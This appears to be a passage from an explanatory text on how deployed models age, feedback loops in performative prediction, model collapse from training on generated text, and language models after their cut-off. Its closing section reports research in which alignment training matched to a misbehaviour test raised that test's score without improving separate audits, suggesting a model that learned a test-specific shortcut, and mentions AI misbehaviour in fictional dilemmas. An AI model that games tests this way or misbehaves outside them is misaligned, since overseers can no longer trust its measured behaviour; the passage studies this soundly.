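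The error grew with the model's age in 91% of the combinations. Sometimes it rose slowly, and sometimes it jumped after a long period of good performance. In other cases the typical error hardly changed but the spread widened, so an average would have hidden the problem. Some errors rose and fell once a year. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had larger seasonal errors than one trained on a full year, as expected, since its training data didn't cover the other seasons.

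Vela and colleagues picked datasets without abrupt changes and concluded that ageing is separate from drift, which can trigger it but not fully explain it. Their best evidence is that two models trained on the same data could age very differently. On one dataset, ridge regression stayed accurate for years while a neural network failed abruptly after about a year.

This evidence supports a weaker conclusion. A frozen model's risk depends only on the model and the distribution of new cases, so the risk changes only if the distribution does. The same change can still raise two models' risk by very different amounts, as it did for the two regression lines fitted to different parts of $y=x^2$. A random forest, for example, predicts averages of its training labels, so unlike a linear model, it can never forecast a share price above the highest it was trained on.

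Vela and colleagues also argue that random training dates minimise the influence of drift. Random dates average out a single change at a particular date, but not the effect of a source that keeps drifting. Suppose the correct value of a coefficient takes a small random step each day, with variance $v$. A coefficient that was exactly right $k$ days ago now has an expected squared error of $kv$, whatever the date of training. Every model would become less accurate as it aged, even though the data had no trend or sudden break.

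The 91% figure is also less general than it seems, because all 32 datasets come from four fields and 26 of them cover flight delays or share prices. Vela and colleagues required models to have good accuracy at the outset, so the figure is little evidence about models that started out poor.

They advise testing how a model ages before choosing it, and measuring its error as often as possible once it is in use. They are wary of automatic refitting, which needs recent labels and can go wrong. Many high-risk industries, including healthcare, have preferred to avoid it.

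### When predictions change the data

A model's predictions can change the process that generates its data, whereas the theory so far has treated such changes as independent of the model. The sepsis alerts could change the doctors' orders, and a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a general theory of such feedback. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the name to "performative utterances", a term from the philosophy of language for statements that change the world instead of describing it.

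Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of cases that results from using the model with parameters $\theta$. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data that it brings about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Refitting does not minimise this quantity. It takes the data that the current model produced and finds the best model for those:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

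A model is performatively stable if refitting returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. The stable model and the optimal model are usually different.

An example that Perdomo and colleagues use for a biased coin also works for loans. Borrowers come in two types, $x=1$ and $x=-1$. The model predicts a default probability of $\tfrac12+\theta x$, but the true probability is $\tfrac12+0.2x+0.25\,\theta x$, because a higher prediction leads to a higher interest rate. With squared loss, each refit gives $\theta_{t+1}=0.2+0.25\,\theta_t$. For the riskier type, starting from $\theta=0$:

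| Model in use | $\theta$ | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 50% | 70% |
| After one refit | 0.2 | 70% | 75% |
| After two | 0.25 | 75% | 76.3% |
| After three | 0.263 | 76.3% | 76.6% |
| Stable | 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% |

Each refit matches past data but slightly mispredicts future outcomes, and the gap shrinks to a quarter of its size each time. The optimal model has $\theta=0.4$. It predicts that 90% of the riskier type will default, but only 80% do. Its average squared error is still lower, 0.170 against 0.179, because more extreme interest rates make the outcomes easier to predict. A bank that minimised performative risk would therefore push risky borrowers into default to reduce its prediction error.

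Refitting doesn't always settle. Perdomo and colleagues give a condition that involves three numbers. The first, $\varepsilon$, limits how far the distribution can move when the parameters move by one unit. The second, $\gamma$, is the least curvature of the loss, which keeps the best model from moving too far when the data change. The third, $\beta$, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Each refit multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. Refitting therefore converges to a single stable model if

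$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Without that condition, it can go on forever. Suppose a traffic forecast gives the chance that a road will jam. If the forecast is below one half, drivers take the road and it jams. If it is one half or more, they avoid the road and it stays clear. Refitting then produces forecasts of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, each completely wrong. Each refit would cause a drift detector to raise another alarm.

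Perdomo and colleagues' condition covers only models whose influence is small enough. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies strong influence, with the example of a video platform. People watch a video partly for its quality and partly because the platform predicted a long watch time and displayed it prominently. Suppose that 10% of the result comes from quality $q$ and 90% from the current prediction $f_t$, so that each refit gives

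$$f_{t+1}=0.1\,q+0.9\,f_t.$$

If a good video ($q=1$) starts with a predicted score of 0 and a bad one ($q=0$) starts with a score of 1, the good video overtakes the bad one at the seventh refit, and the scores eventually converge to the videos' quality. The platform's influence is equally strong in every round, but the effect of the starting scores shrinks with each refit because quality also affects the scores every time.

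If the platform's influence is stronger, with a factor of 1.5 in place of 0.9, the scores grow without limit and the bad video stays ahead. Hardt's remedy is a penalty on large predictions. Adding the square of the prediction to the squared error halves the result of every refit:

$$f_{t+1}=\frac{0.1\,q+1.5\,f_t}{2}.$$

The bad video's score now falls to 0 and the good one's rises to 0.2, so the ranking is right even though the scale is wrong. The penalty here keeps the feedback under control, whereas penalties elsewhere in statistics mostly guard against fitting noise.

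The result holds only if the platform keeps showing every video to somebody. If it stops showing the good one, it collects no new data on that video, and no penalty can make up for the missing data. Hardt also assumes that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model and, in the simplest version, that the strength of the feedback stays constant. More generally, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that researchers have demonstrated many of the proposed remedies only in theory or on synthetic data.

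### Training on model outputs

Language models are in a similar loop, because the text they write ends up in the training data for later models. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and others raised the fear of "model collapse", in which repeated training on generated text degrades a model, and rare material is lost first.

The mechanism requires only repeated sampling. If one text in a thousand concerns a rare disease, and each model reproduces the frequencies in its training set exactly, a training set of 1,000 real texts has a 37% chance of containing nothing about the disease. A model trained on such a set never writes about the disease, and neither does any model trained on its output. If each new training set consists only of 1,000 texts from the previous model, the chance that the disease has vanished is 73% by the fifth training set and 84% by the tenth. A common subject could last far longer.

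Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied, also in 2024, that developers don't usually discard their old data. In the example, if every text stays in the pool, the disease can disappear only if it was absent from the first 1,000 real texts. The chance of that stays at 37% however many generations follow.

The same difference shows up in common quantities. Suppose a model estimates an average from $n$ real measurements with variance $\sigma^2$, then generates $n$ new ones around its estimate for the next model. If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds a fresh sampling error, and after $t$ generations the variance of the estimate is $t\sigma^2/n$. If the batches accumulate, the $k$-th batch makes up only a share $1/k$ of the pool, so its error counts for $1/k^2$ of that variance. The total is

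$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots\Big)\;<\;1.65\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

which stays bounded forever. Accumulation stops the errors from piling up, but it doesn't remove the errors of the first model.

Closing the gap between the model and the true distribution takes fresh real data. Hardt calculates how fast the gap closes when samples are so large that random sampling error is negligible. If a share $\lambda$ of each new training set is text from the latest model and the rest is real, each round multiplies the gap by $\lambda$. With 90% generated text, 35% of the original gap is left after ten rounds and 0.5% after fifty. The gap still closes if the real share shrinks over time, as long as the shares add up to infinity. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are enough, but 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on are not.

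Keeping all the old data protects against collapse but makes this correction much slower. If every round adds a batch as large as the original dataset, again with 10% real text, 81% of the gap is left after ten rounds and 70% after fifty. The model would be slow to follow a changing world for the same reason. The window formula for concept drift describes a similar trade-off.

These calculations treat a model as a perfect copy of its training data. Real models smooth the data they learn from, and developers filter the data they collect. These changes can narrow or widen the gap between the model and the true process.

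### Language models after their cut-off

A language model's weights reflect text up to some date, its training cut-off. Later text contains new names and subjects, which is a covariate shift. The answers to some questions also change, such as who leads a country, which is a concept shift. Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues found in 2021 that language models predicted text less well the longer after their cut-off it was written. Making the models larger did not solve the problem, since a larger model can store more of its training text but still has no data from after the cut-off.

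One remedy is to continue training on new text, but this can make the model worse at what it learned before. Suppose a model with two coefficients has learned that the input $(1,0)$ should give 1, and its coefficients are $(1,0)$. It then trains on a single new example, in which $(1,1)$ should give 3. Gradient descent changes both coefficients equally and stops at $(2,1)$. The model now fits the new example but gives 2 for the old input. The coefficients $(1,2)$ would have fitted both examples, and gradient descent would have found them if the old example had stayed in the training data.

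Mixing old examples into the new training data is called replay. *TiC-LM* (2025), a benchmark made from 114 successive snapshots of the web, tested it. With a suitable training schedule and a fixed share of older text, continued training predicted unseen web text about as well as training a new model from scratch, using 2.6 times less computation. Replay was crucial for general web text but less so in some specialised areas. Old text helps preserve facts that still hold, but it also repeats outdated ones, so no single share of old text is best for all subjects.

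The other remedy is retrieval, in which the system looks up documents and adds them to the model's input. The weights don't change, so the model keeps what it learned, and a fact can be available minutes after somebody publishes it. But retrieval helps only if the system searches when it should, finds a current page, and answers from that page instead of from the older fact in the weights. It also helps less with knowledge that no single page contains, such as how programmers' habits have changed.

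### Alignment training as a narrow fit

Developers also train language models to behave well. They can train on some thousands of situations, but they want good behaviour in every situation that users will create. Many different dispositions could produce the right answers in training, just as a cow's shape and the grass beneath it both predicted the label "cow".

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far such training carries over, using the company's older Claude models. Training directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved the score on that test, but not the results of separate audits. Training material that looked much less like the test worked better. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a set of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Documents about the principles Anthropic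 wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AI systems that behave well.

One would expect the first result if the model had learned a rule specific to the test. As with other shortcuts, similar held-out cases would not have revealed this. The better results are encouraging, but they come from older models, and fictional dilemmas may differ from situations in deployment. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.
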